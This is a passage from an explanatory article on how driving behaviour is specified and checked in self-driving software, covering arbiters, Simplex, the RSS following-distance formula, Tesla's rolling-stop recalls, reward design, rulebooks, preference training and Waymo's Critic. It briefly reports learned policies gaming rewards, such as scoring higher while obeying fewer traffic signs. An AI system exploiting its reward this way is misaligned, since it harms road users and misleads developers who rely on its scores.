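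In NVIDIA's own driving tests, the very large teacher model did only modestly better than a smaller, older model, Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. In an open-loop test on 1,434 difficult recordings, each model proposed several paths per recording. The large model's best path was on average 0.911 metres from the one the car took, compared with 0.916 metres for the small model. In closed-loop simulation of 913 scenes, the large model scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and the small one 1.37 ± 0.10, so the ranges overlap. The difference was clearer in answering questions about driving scenes, where the large model scored 79.2 and the small one 74.2. None of these tests measures how well the distilled version drives. A student model can also copy its teacher's mistakes and add some of its own, so developers have to test the network that goes into the car.

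### NVIDIA: two planners and an arbiter

NVIDIA sells driving software to carmakers, and its DRIVE AV system runs two complete planners side by side. NVIDIA describes one as a safety-certified stack for perception and planning, and the other as an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo. ("Stack" is the industry's word for a set of programs that work together.)

The classical stack and the learned model both receive the roundabout frame. The classical stack detects the hatchback, predicts its course and plans a path. If its prediction ignores indicators, it will plan to stop at the line. The learned model may have detected the hatchback's indicator and plan to enter the roundabout. What the conference report calls an arbitration layer evaluates the two paths in real time and selects one.

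The arbiter's criteria strongly affect how the car drives. If it always selects the more cautious path, the car will wait for the hatchback as the older software would. The classical stack adds little if the arbiter nearly always selects the learned model's path. *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, a blog post by the software supplier Spyrosoft, describes the arbiter as choosing the safer and more comfortable path, within an outer limit set by a mathematical rule called the Safety Force Field. But safety and comfort can conflict, so somebody at NVIDIA or the carmaker has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

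The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, already pairs a learned driving system with a classical stack. NVIDIA presents the classical stack as redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The system is sold as Level 2++, so the driver must also supervise it.

### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Tesla's best argument for a single network is that separate modules can lose information when they pass results to each other. Suppose the perception module assigns a 60 percent probability to a shape by the kerb being a bin bag and 40 percent to it being a crouching child. If it passes on only the label "bag", the planner has no information about the possible child and can't slow the car in response. Engineers could pass on the probabilities too, but they would have to do the same for every object, position and prediction in the scene. Elluswamy calls the interface between perception and planning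 "very ill-defined" and says that it can lose critical information. In a single network, engineers don't have to decide in advance what information the later layers will need.

Joint training also gives perception and planning the same goal. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy as saying that the gradients flow from the controls back to the sensor inputs, so training optimises the whole network. The network also takes a predictable amount of time to produce an action, whereas software with many branches may take longer in a complicated scene. Elluswamy adds that engineers cannot write down everything people want from a driver.

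Elluswamy concedes that modular software is easier to debug, but says the ceiling on its performance is quite low. His evidence includes videos of Teslas on narrow Chinese mountain roads, including one that reversed a long way to let another car pass. He says the first version Tesla released in China had trained on no Chinese data. That is impressive if true, but the company chose the clips, and they don't show how often the network fails on such roads.

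Kendall is also sceptical about adding rules to a learned system. He told Sequoia Capital that combining a rule-based stack with a learned one often gets "the worst of both worlds" or adds cost and complexity. NVIDIA's arbiter illustrates the concern, since its customers have to maintain two planners and decide between them.

Waymo's main argument against purely end-to-end designs concerns what happens when a learned planner is wrong. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said the company had found such designs "not able to meet our safety bar" for a service of its size. He argued that even the largest AI models produce false information, and that a car cannot undo its action and try again. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* adds that vision-language models are too slow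 for real-time control and too poor at spatial reasoning to drive on their own.

Waymo has tried the alternative in a research model, EMMA, which went directly from camera data to a planned path. The company's researchers reported that EMMA had weak spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. Dmitri Dolgov, one of Waymo's chief executives, told Understanding AI that such a model makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. He also wants to be able to prove that the system is safe. With distinct parts, engineers who know what was on the street can check the encoder's list for omissions without having to judge the whole drive.

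Waymo and Tesla agree on more than their public statements suggest. Waymo has also given up its many small modules, because it could no longer maintain them, and Tesla's argument for joint training applies to Waymo's model as well. Understanding AI concludes that without the sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's model would be very similar to Tesla's and Wayve's. The companies still disagree about whether the car should rely on readable outputs and extra sensors, and whether it needs a separate check.

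All of these speakers have a commercial interest in the debate. Tesla and Wayve attract investors by promising a simpler route to driverless cars, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with its long head start. There is little independent evidence. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) finds a lack of comprehensive studies that compare the designs directly, and no standard benchmark for comparing them fairly. The paper is a narrative review by a single author, so it may have missed some work. Kapse also tested a checklist for choosing an architecture, which agreed with the design of seven out of ten published systems. This test measured agreement with the choices engineers tend to make, so it doesn't show which design drives more safely.

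The companies' safety figures do not show how much the network's architecture contributes to safety either. Waymo reports more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, and Elluswamy says that driving with Full Self-Driving is twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually. Even if both figures are accurate, they describe whole services, which differ in more than architecture. Waymo's cars have lidar, detailed maps and a limited operating domain, while most Teslas have a person ready to take over. A fair test would compare two designs with the same sensors, training data and roads.

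Many developers have adopted hybrid systems without waiting for such a test. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, a partner at PwC Consulting said at the Japanese conference that hybrids, which use rules to enforce safety limits and an end-to-end network to judge the situation, are now the mainstream.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The idea of putting a trusted check around an untrusted controller is older than these cars. Engineers developed one version of it, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s for upgrading control software safely. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes its three components:

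- The advanced controller does the driving in normal conditions. It can be as complicated as its designers like, and it aims for comfort and progress as well as safety.
- The baseline controller is simple. It may only be able to brake gently in its lane, but engineers can analyse everything it does.
- The decision module monitors the situation and switches to the baseline controller before the car leaves the region in which that controller can still keep it safe.

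If the decision module waits until a collision is imminent to switch to the baseline controller, braking may no longer be enough. It therefore needs a condition that it can check now and that guarantees a safe outcome if the baseline controller takes over at once. The advanced controller can resume when the danger has passed.

With Simplex, nobody has to prove anything about the neural network. Even if the network proposes a dangerous path, the car will still be safe if the decision module and the baseline controller work and their assumptions hold. This makes Simplex attractive for learned controllers, which have far too many weights for anyone to analyse by hand.

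Waymo's validation layer has a similar purpose but is not a plain example of Simplex. Waymo describes it as a separate, "AI-based" system that compares every proposed path with physical constraints and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop", and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A learned checker can recognise situations that no short formula covers. But the argument for Simplex depends on people understanding the checker better than the system it checks, and a second neural network has some of the same weaknesses as the first. Waymo does not publish which parts of the layer are learned, how often it rejects a path or what the car does when that happens.

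### A safe following distance

Engineers need an exact definition of "safe" to build a decision module. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires that a car never cause a crash and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It doesn't require absolute safety, because a car with others on every side on a motorway can't stop them all from swerving into it. RSS puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or take the right of way by force. They should be careful where they can't see far, and avoid any crash that they can avoid without causing another.

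The rule about the car in front leads to a minimum distance. Suppose the lead car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind needs some time to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that time. It then brakes until it stops. The required gap is the distance that the rear car covers, minus the distance that the lead car covers:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

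Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Let both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. During the response time, the rear car covers 10 metres at its original speed and another 0.4 metres because it accelerates, and its speed rises to 21.5. It needs 57.8 metres to brake from there. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore

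10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

which is a little over two seconds of driving. If engineers assume that the rear car will brake at 6 instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the safe distance to about 24 metres. The traffic is the same in both cases, and only a number that people chose has changed.

The required gap also depends on the response time. With a response time of one second and the original braking rate, the gap is about 63 metres. Hasuo cites one published set of values (0.3 seconds, 2, 4 and 8), which gives 34 metres at the same speed.

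The proof that this distance is enough is short. Because the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, the gap between them is smallest either at the start or after both have stopped. The cars are apart at the start, and the formula makes that gap large enough that they don't collide before they stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then extend the result to a whole drive. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car responds by braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. No crash can happen during these episodes or between them.

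*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical arguments about moving systems, to repeat the proof for motion along the lane. Such a check can catch a mistake in the reasoning, but it can't show that real cars behave as the formula assumes.

In traffic, the car needs a safe distance from every vehicle around it, and RSS treats each pair of vehicles separately. A car behind a van and beside a motorcycle calculates its maximum allowed acceleration for each and applies the stricter limit. This keeps the calculation quick, and it works because the rules never require the car to speed up for one vehicle while braking for another.

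RSS fits into Simplex with little adjustment. As Hasuo explains, the decision module checks whether the gap is about to become unsafe, and the baseline controller brakes if it is. A neural network can drive the rest of the time.

### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the parameters, because these define what road users may assume about one another. The hardest parameter to set is B, the front car's maximum braking, because the car behind cannot measure how good the front car's brakes are. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres rather than 25, and in the worst case the rear car hits it even if it kept exactly the required distance.

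For safety, engineers could assume stronger braking by the car in front. As B grows, the last term of the formula shrinks towards zero and the gap in the example approaches 68 metres. The car then treats every vehicle in front as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal traffic. Different values may suit robotic and human drivers, or wet and dry roads. More protection against rare events makes it harder to keep up with other cars, and mathematics alone cannot determine the right balance.

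### Where the checks fail

A distance rule applies only to objects that the car has detected. If perception misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, the formula has no position or speed to use, and a path straight through the person passes the check. Smaller errors can also make the check pass when it should fail. This happens if the car ahead is 40 metres away, perception estimates 45 metres, and the rule requires 43. Hasuo regards neural networks as a major source of such errors, so replacing a learned planner with a formula removes only part of the uncertainty.

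The usual remedy is a second way of detecting objects. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect each object. If each missed one pedestrian in a thousand and their failures were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. In practice, fog or an unusual shape may make both fail at once, which greatly reduces the benefit. NVIDIA's classical stack has its own perception, which should help. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but also says that the readable objects from its main model support validation in the car and that the world decoder produces signals for checking paths. Insofar as the layer uses those outputs, it may miss the same objects as the main model.

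Other dangers depend on what a scene means and have little to do with distance. A car could pass Waymo's burning vehicle with plenty of room, satisfy every formula in RSS and still take its passengers past a fire. The school bus cases that NHTSA is investigating raise a similar problem. The road beside a stopped bus is often empty, but the law tells drivers to wait because children may be about to cross. Engineers can write a rule against passing a stopped school bus, but the check still needs something, almost certainly a neural network, to recognise the bus and its signals. A police officer's hand signals are even harder to handle, since they can require the car to break a rule that normally applies.

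No list of rules is complete, either, because people have to formulate each RSS rule and prove it correct for a particular kind of situation, and there are a great many kinds. Hasuo suggests using the rules that exist and relying on the advanced controller elsewhere. That is sensible, but it leaves the network unchecked in unusual situations, where its training data are likely to be scarcest.

Checks can also make a car too cautious. Suppose the car keeps its 43 metres in busy traffic and another driver moves into the gap. The distance is now too short, so the baseline controller brakes until the gap is safe again, and then another driver moves in and the car has to brake again. Passengers would find this unpleasant, and a driver behind might not expect the braking. Hasuo acknowledges that these responses can be harsh. One proposed extension lets the car swerve as well as brake, which reduces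 the distance it needs, but engineers must also prove that there is room to swerve.

Even stopping can be the wrong response. A baseline controller that halts the car keeps it from hitting whatever is in front, but the car may stop on a level crossing or in a fast motorway lane. Engineers can add conditions about where it may stop, but each one makes the controller slightly more complex.

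## What programmers specify when they no longer write the driving rules

Engineers still write some driving rules, such as a minimum following distance for an onboard check. But most of a learned controller's behaviour depends on the recordings developers choose, the labels people attach to them, the terms of the reward, and the scores developers use to compare versions. Tesla has handled stop signs with both written rules and learned behaviour, and its experience shows how the two approaches differ.

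### Two kinds of rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla gave customers who were testing its Full Self-Driving software a function called "rolling stop", which its engineers had deliberately written. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), it let a car pass through an all-way stop (a junction with a stop sign on every approach) at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 kilometres per hour) without halting if seven conditions held: the function was on in the car's settings; the junction was an all-way stop; the car was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour; it had detected no relevant moving cars nearby; it had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists; it had a good enough view; and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

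Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then decided to recall 53,822 cars. The company knew of no collisions caused by the function, and Insurance Journal (2022) quoted Musk as saying "there were no safety issues". The repair was easy because a software update could switch the function off.

A year later, NHTSA raised concerns about how the same software behaved in four kinds of road setting and asked Tesla to file another recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*. The recall covered 362,758 cars, and Fortune (2023) reported that incomplete stops were among the faults.

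Version 12 no longer had a rolling-stop function to switch off when Musk demonstrated it that August. During the drive, Elluswamy cited data Tesla had analysed and said that only 0.5 percent of people stop at stop signs. A network that copies people would therefore roll through nearly every time. Tesla trained it to stop because, according to Musk, regulators insisted. The training hadn't fully worked. Kothari describes the car slowing at one stop sign but driving over the painted line without stopping.

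Tesla hasn't explained in detail how it changed the training, but one obvious way is to change the mix of examples. If Elluswamy's figure applies to each approach to a stop sign, a log of a million approaches would have 5,000 that end in a full stop and 995,000 that don't. Developers could delete the 995,000, but many of the remaining drivers may have stopped only because another car was coming, so the network might learn to stop for traffic rather than for the sign. Developers could instead count each full stop 199 times, which would give the two groups equal weight.

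Choosing a weight like 199 is as much a decision about driving as setting the limit of 5.6 miles per hour, but the weight is much harder to inspect. NHTSA could read the seven conditions and object to them before anybody had crashed. A regulator can't tell from the weight how fast the car will cross the line, so somebody has to test the trained network.

### Choosing the examples

Developers have to select data even when nothing has gone wrong, because they have far more than they can use. Teslarati reports Elluswamy's claim that Tesla's fleet can supply the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day and that software picks out the most valuable samples. During the 2023 demonstration, Musk said that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving. Tesla therefore has to define "mediocre" in some way, and the definition it chooses affects what the car learns.

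*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how Waymo made one such selection, for a public dataset of rare situations that researchers can use to train and test end-to-end systems. The team first sorted driving logs into 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and debris on the road, each with its own search criteria. A program applied these criteria with the help of a vision-language model. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, it kept 6,888 miles. People then reviewed the results and kept about 30 percent, or roughly 0.03 percent of the original driving.

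The search criteria are also handwritten rules, but they select the network's training data instead of directly controlling the car. If they miss a kind of event, the network trains on few examples of it, even if the fleet has recorded it often. Xu and colleagues also included a "Spotlight" category of difficult scenes that people had picked by hand. This dataset is for research, and Waymo doesn't publish the criteria it uses to select training data for its own cars.

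### Learning values from drivers

Elluswamy argues that a car's values are too subtle to write down, so developers should get them from human driving. He gives the example of a driver who can go through a puddle or briefly enter the empty oncoming lane to avoid it. The better choice depends on how deep the puddle looks and how far ahead the driver can see. Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the thought experiment about a runaway tram that will kill different people depending on which track it takes. He thinks a network trained on recordings of people driving also learns their values.

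*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for his view. It examines a widely used score for planned paths, which multiplies safety factors, such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights, by a weighted average of other qualities, such as progress, comfort and lane keeping. A path gets zero for lane keeping if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds, and full marks otherwise.

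The researchers applied the score to recorded drives by trained operators, whose driving should be close to perfect. The operators averaged only 0.87 out of 1 for lane keeping on the test scenes, often losing points for sensible behaviour such as moving over to pass a stopped vehicle. Song and colleagues then paired human paths with alternatives that made the opposite trade-off between lane keeping and progress. An expert preferred the human path in 608 of 663 pairs, so the drivers had evidently handled this trade-off better than the half-metre rule did.

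In another 503 pairs, the human had made less progress than the alternative, and the expert preferred the human's path in only 304 of them (60 percent). Drivers are a weaker guide to how cautious a car should be, at least in these scenes, which the researchers chose because they were ambiguous. The only expert was the paper's main author, who discarded pairs that were too close to call.

The main objection to Elluswamy's argument is that recordings show what people do, which may differ from what they ought to do. By his own figure, 99.5 percent of drivers roll through stop signs, so nearly all the recorded examples would show a manoeuvre that the law forbids. Drivers may be right about empty junctions and the law too strict, but more recordings can't settle that question, because people who disagree about it already agree about what drivers do.

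Recorded habits also reflect drivers' interests. A driver who rolls through a stop sign saves a few seconds, while a pedestrian on the crossing bears much of the risk and has no recording in the training set. Tesla also selects the driving samples it considers good, and it overrode drivers' habit at stop signs. Elluswamy's argument is strongest for puddles, where there is no clear rule and most drivers do something reasonable. It is much weaker where the law or safety requires something that most drivers don't do.

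### The price of a crash

With reinforcement learning, developers don't have to accept what drivers usually do, but they have to put numbers on what they want. Suppose the reward gives 1 point for every second saved and deducts 1,000 points for a crash. The car is waiting at the roundabout, and it can save five seconds by entering a small gap now. If p is the probability that this causes a crash, entering increases the expected reward whenever

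5 − 1,000p > 0

which means whenever p is below 0.005, or 0.5 percent. A policy that maximises this reward will accept a risk of almost one crash in 200 attempts to save five seconds. To limit the risk to one in ten million, the developers would have to set the penalty at 5 ÷ 0.0000001, or 50 million points. A penalty of 1,000 may look severe next to a reward of 1, but it implies a willingness to crash that nobody would defend.

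A penalty of 50 million creates a different problem early in training. A half-trained policy that crashes once in a hundred attempts would lose 500,000 points per attempt on average and gain five. It can score better by never moving, and once it learns this, it gets no more practice. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves, until the penalty reflects the risk people would accept on real roads.

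They also suggest expressing every term in money, so that developers don't have to decide for themselves how many seconds of delay equal a crash. Government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was 11.6 million dollars per statistical life. For example, if a passenger's time is worth 20 dollars an hour, five seconds are worth about 2.8 cents, which would justify a risk of one death in about 420 million attempts. Injuries and damage would lower the acceptable risk further. A developer who sets a crash penalty and a reward for speed has already implicitly put a price on a life, even though many people dislike doing so.

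### Rewards in published research

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and related settings, so they corresponded with most of the researchers.

At least 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, which means giving points for behaviour that usually helps rather than for the result the designers want. Examples include staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes. Shaping can make training faster, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In one project, the cars drove poor racing lines partly because their reward favoured the middle of the track.

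The reviewers then compared two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but a simple reward can score the crash higher. If a car earns 1 point per metre on a one-kilometre route and loses 100 for a crash, the crashed trip scores 500 − 100 = 400 points and the parked car scores zero. Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

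Raising the penalty to 600 points would fix the ranking in this example, since the crashed trip would score −100. But a completed trip earns 1,000 points, enough to offset ten such crashes. These eleven trips cover six kilometres, so driving would still score higher than parking as long as the car averaged more than 600 metres per crash. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for each of the nine published rewards. Even under the strictest, driving would score higher than parking for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American.

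These results don't describe the cars on the road today. The papers are academic work from 2021 or earlier, one of the nine projects concerned a racing game, and the estimate for drunk teenagers is rough. Companies seldom publish their rewards. The review is more useful for showing how researchers choose such numbers. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. They chose crash penalties that made training work and did not derive them from an acceptable level of risk.

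Some goals are hard to express as numbers. A natural measure of progress is the share of the route covered, but a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway then scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues prefer the second. Obeying the law is also hard to measure, because penalties include fines, hours in court and sometimes prison time, with no obvious way to add them up.

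Newer projects still face these difficulties. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, surveyed methods for improving a policy after it has learned by imitation, and found that researchers usually tune the weights by hand. They warn that a combined score can rise because the policy exploits an easy component, even though its driving does not improve overall. In the simulator project at Qualcomm, the policy similarly completed slightly more of its short routes but obeyed far fewer traffic signs.

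Yang and colleagues also note that many teams use a benchmark's score directly as their reward. The half-metre limit for lane keeping then becomes part of what the network learns, so whoever wrote the benchmark helps decide how the car passes a parked van.

### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

In a weighted sum of goals, enough small gains can make up for a serious fault. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed ranking the goals instead. They worked at nuTonomy, a developer of driverless cars, and used this method in its vehicles.

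In a rulebook, each rule is a function r that measures how badly an outcome x violates it, with r(x) = 0 for full compliance. For a speed rule, Censi and colleagues prefer to measure how long the car is over the limit, or to multiply that time by the excess speed. If the rule just returned 1 for any violation, going far over the limit would count as no worse than going slightly over. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision slows down as much as it can.

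The rulebook then ranks the rules by priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranking rule that x violates less. For example, a car comes up behind a stationary vehicle and has four possible paths:

- Path a stops behind the vehicle and gets stuck.
- Path b squeezes past inside the lane but comes too close.
- Path c crosses the lane line and leaves enough room.
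- Path d does the same as c but takes a longer way round.

In one ranking, avoiding getting stuck comes first, keeping the path short comes last, and lane keeping and clearance fall in between. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the paths from best to worst are c, d, b and a. If the two rules are swapped, the path order becomes b, c, d and a. The rulebook can also leave the order of these two rules open, in which case c is still better than d and a is still the worst, but b has no fixed place relative to c or d. A regulator could publish an incomplete ranking like this and let each manufacturer decide the rest.

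The order of the rules can change which collision the planner chooses. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. They limited braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, at which the car needs almost 13 metres to stop, so it can't avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to slow down. When the researchers ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that would be someone else's, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

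A manufacturer worried about lawsuits may prefer the second order, while the people in the vehicles would probably prefer the gentler crash. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation, rather than engineers, should set priorities concerning safety and liability after public debate.

Engineers who use rulebooks still have to choose some numbers. A rulebook compares outcomes, but a car has to act before the outcome is certain, and any trip carries some risk of a collision. If the top rule simply minimised that risk, the car would always stay parked. Engineers could ignore risks below a certain level, but then they would have to choose the level. They may also need weights to combine rules of equal rank. Engineers also have many rules to write. NuTonomy's production software had about 15 for a limited operating domain, and the company estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts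 or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks for a planner that searches through possible paths. In principle, engineers could also use a rulebook to rank paths that a neural network proposes, since rulebooks specify outcomes but not how the planner finds them.

### Training on preferences

People often find it easier to say which of two drives is better than to explain why or to give each a score. Preference-based training uses such comparisons directly. Yang and colleagues take direct preference optimisation (DPO) as the standard method. Its loss for one pair of paths is

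L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)) ] )

where y₁ is the path that the judge preferred and y₂ the one the judge rejected. π(y) is the probability that the network now gives to a path, and π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the effect.

For a stop sign, y₁ could be a full stop and y₂ a rolling stop, and nobody has to give either one a numerical score. At first π and π₀ are equal, so the expression in square brackets is zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, if training doubles the probability of the full stop and halves that of the rolling stop, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

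Someone still has to choose and label the pairs, and the labels can depend on who does it, since a passenger in a hurry might prefer the rolling stop when a traffic officer wouldn't. Yang and colleagues describe projects that get their pairs from moments when an expert took over from the car, from written safety scores, or from a model that compares images of the two paths. They caution that training achieves little if the pairs don't involve a real trade-off, such as one between comfort and safety.

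Ratings can also show where human driving falls short. For part of their dataset, Xu and colleagues asked experts to rate three possible five-second paths in each scene from 0 to 10. A new path's score depends on how closely it matches the rated ones. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 8.13 for the recorded human driving, so the experts evidently saw room for improvement.

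The same project improved its score with preference-based training. Its researchers found that a network trained on one recorded path per scene kept proposing similar paths, which left few real alternatives to choose from. They therefore had the network generate paths for eight different driving intents before comparing them. This raised its score on unseen scenes from 7.681 to 8.211, which is 0.08 points above the human average. However, the test was open-loop, and such a small lead is hard to interpret. Song and colleagues object that the ratings have no public scoring guide, so outsiders can't tell what separates a 7 from an 8.

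### Waymo's Critic and the people behind a judge

Human raters can compare thousands of paths but not millions of miles of driving. Waymo therefore uses a learned model, the Critic, to look for poor driving on the road and in simulation. Waymo says it tunes the Critic to detect problems ranging from safety and traffic-law violations to jerky turns and uncomfortable braking. The Critic covers the millions of miles the fleet drives each week and tens of billions in simulation, so engineers can work on the hardest cases.

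Waymo distils a large version of the Critic into a smaller one, as it does with the driving software, and the smaller version goes through the driving logs. Waymo says the Critic also helps train the driving policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. A mistake in the Critic's standards can therefore affect the driving as well as the reports about it.

This influence is probably growing. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of skilled human drivers, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its human mileage. When the Critic flags a poor manoeuvre, Waymo generates a better alternative and trains on that. Elluswamy's argument about learning values from people applies less well to this process, because the recordings increasingly show the car's own driving. The Critic helps determine which parts of that driving need to change.

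Waymo says that without a strong Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But the company builds the Critic, the simulator and the driving software from the same foundation model. If that model has learned to treat some dangerous situation as normal, the driving software may handle it badly and the Critic may not flag the error. Waymo also uses other evaluation methods and expert human judgement before it releases a new version, which should catch some of these errors. It doesn't publish who labels the Critic's examples, or how the Critic weighs a passenger's comfort against a few seconds' delay.

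Song and colleagues built a much smaller judge, but they describe where its standards came from. The main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs, refining a written guideline along the way. The team used two shortcuts to label the 4,564 training pairs. Where lane keeping conflicted with progress, they marked the human's path as better. Where only progress differed, they turned the author's guideline into instructions for GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, and had it choose the better path. On test pairs where only progress differed, GPT-5's choices matched the author's 82 percent of the time. The finished judge matched the author's labels on 76 percent of all test pairs, which the researchers report was well above the rate for existing scores.

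Nearly all of this judge's standards therefore come from one person's guideline and the assumption that human drivers are usually right. Always choosing the human's path would have matched the author's choice in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, or 78 percent. The judge isn't told which path is the human's, so comparing its accuracy with that figure isn't fair, but the judge may have learned partly to recognise human driving rather than good driving.

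Knox and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to evaluate a learned reward function without already knowing the right one. They suggest using their simple comparisons as a partial check. Engineers could have the function score a crash and a parked car, or two recordings of the same empty junction, one in which the car stops fully and one in which it rolls through at 5 miles per hour. For the second pair, the engineers would first have to agree on which recording should score higher. Tesla and NHTSA disagreed about this in 2022.

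## Finding and correcting faults in a learned driving system

A car in service will sometimes drive in a way its developer didn't want, and people then have to find the cause and change the software. If the car follows written rules, most of that work is editing them, but if it uses a learned policy, engineers have to change what the network trains on and then find out what else the training changed.

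### Two ways to repair the same mistake

Suppose a car that follows written rules pulls out too close in front of a hatchback at the roundabout. An engineer finds the rule that makes the car wait for any vehicle due at the entry within four seconds, changes the four to a five and reruns the tests. She can predict most of the effect beforehand. The car will now also wait for vehicles that are between four and five seconds away, and its rules for traffic lights and pedestrians won't change. If the edit turns out badly, she can undo it.

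A learned policy that makes the same mistake has no such number to change. Waymo describes its own repair procedure as an "outer learning loop", which runs in this order:

1. The Critic, Waymo's learned judge of driving quality, goes through the fleet's driverless trips and flags poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better behaviour for the flagged events. At the roundabout, this could be a path on which the car waits for the hatchback.
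3. The driving policy trains on these new examples.
4. The retrained policy drives in the simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone.
5. Waymo releases the new version only if its safety framework confirms that there is no unreasonable risk.

One flagged event is rarely enough for step 3. A network trained on a single near miss may learn to wait only when the other vehicle is a silver hatchback and it is drizzling. Engineers therefore need variations in which the other vehicle is a van, arrives faster or appears at dusk. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo took a similar approach when preparing its cars for freeways. It changed its own car's behaviour, the actions of other road users and the conditions in synthetic scenarios to produce varied training examples.

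Retraining takes more work than changing a four to a five in a written rule, but it can correct faults that nobody knows how to fix with a rule. If the car misjudges drivers who wave it into a roundabout, a team can collect examples of waving drivers without defining a wave.

### How a repair causes a new fault

Engineers use the word "regression" for a fault that a new version introduces into something the old version did well. An invented network with only two weights is enough to show how retraining can cause one. It calculates how hard to brake, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), as

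braking = w₁ × (large stationary vehicle) + w₂ × (flashing red light)

where each input is 1 if the car detects the thing and 0 if it doesn't. At first w₁ is 0.1 and w₂ is 0.3. The car brakes at 0.4 for a stopped school bus, which is large and has flashing lights, and at 0.1 for a parked lorry.

The developers want the car to brake fully for school buses, so they train the network only on school buses. Both inputs are 1 for a bus, so every update raises both weights by the same amount, and the error disappears when they reach 0.4 and 0.6. The car now stops for school buses, but it also brakes four times as hard as before for every parked lorry.

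One remedy is to train on lorries as well, with the old value of 0.1 as the target. Training then settles at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.9, which is right for both vehicles. But it also raises the car's braking from 0.3 to 0.9 for a bicycle with a flashing rear light, which is not a large vehicle. Bicycles were not in the training data, and perhaps not in the tests either.

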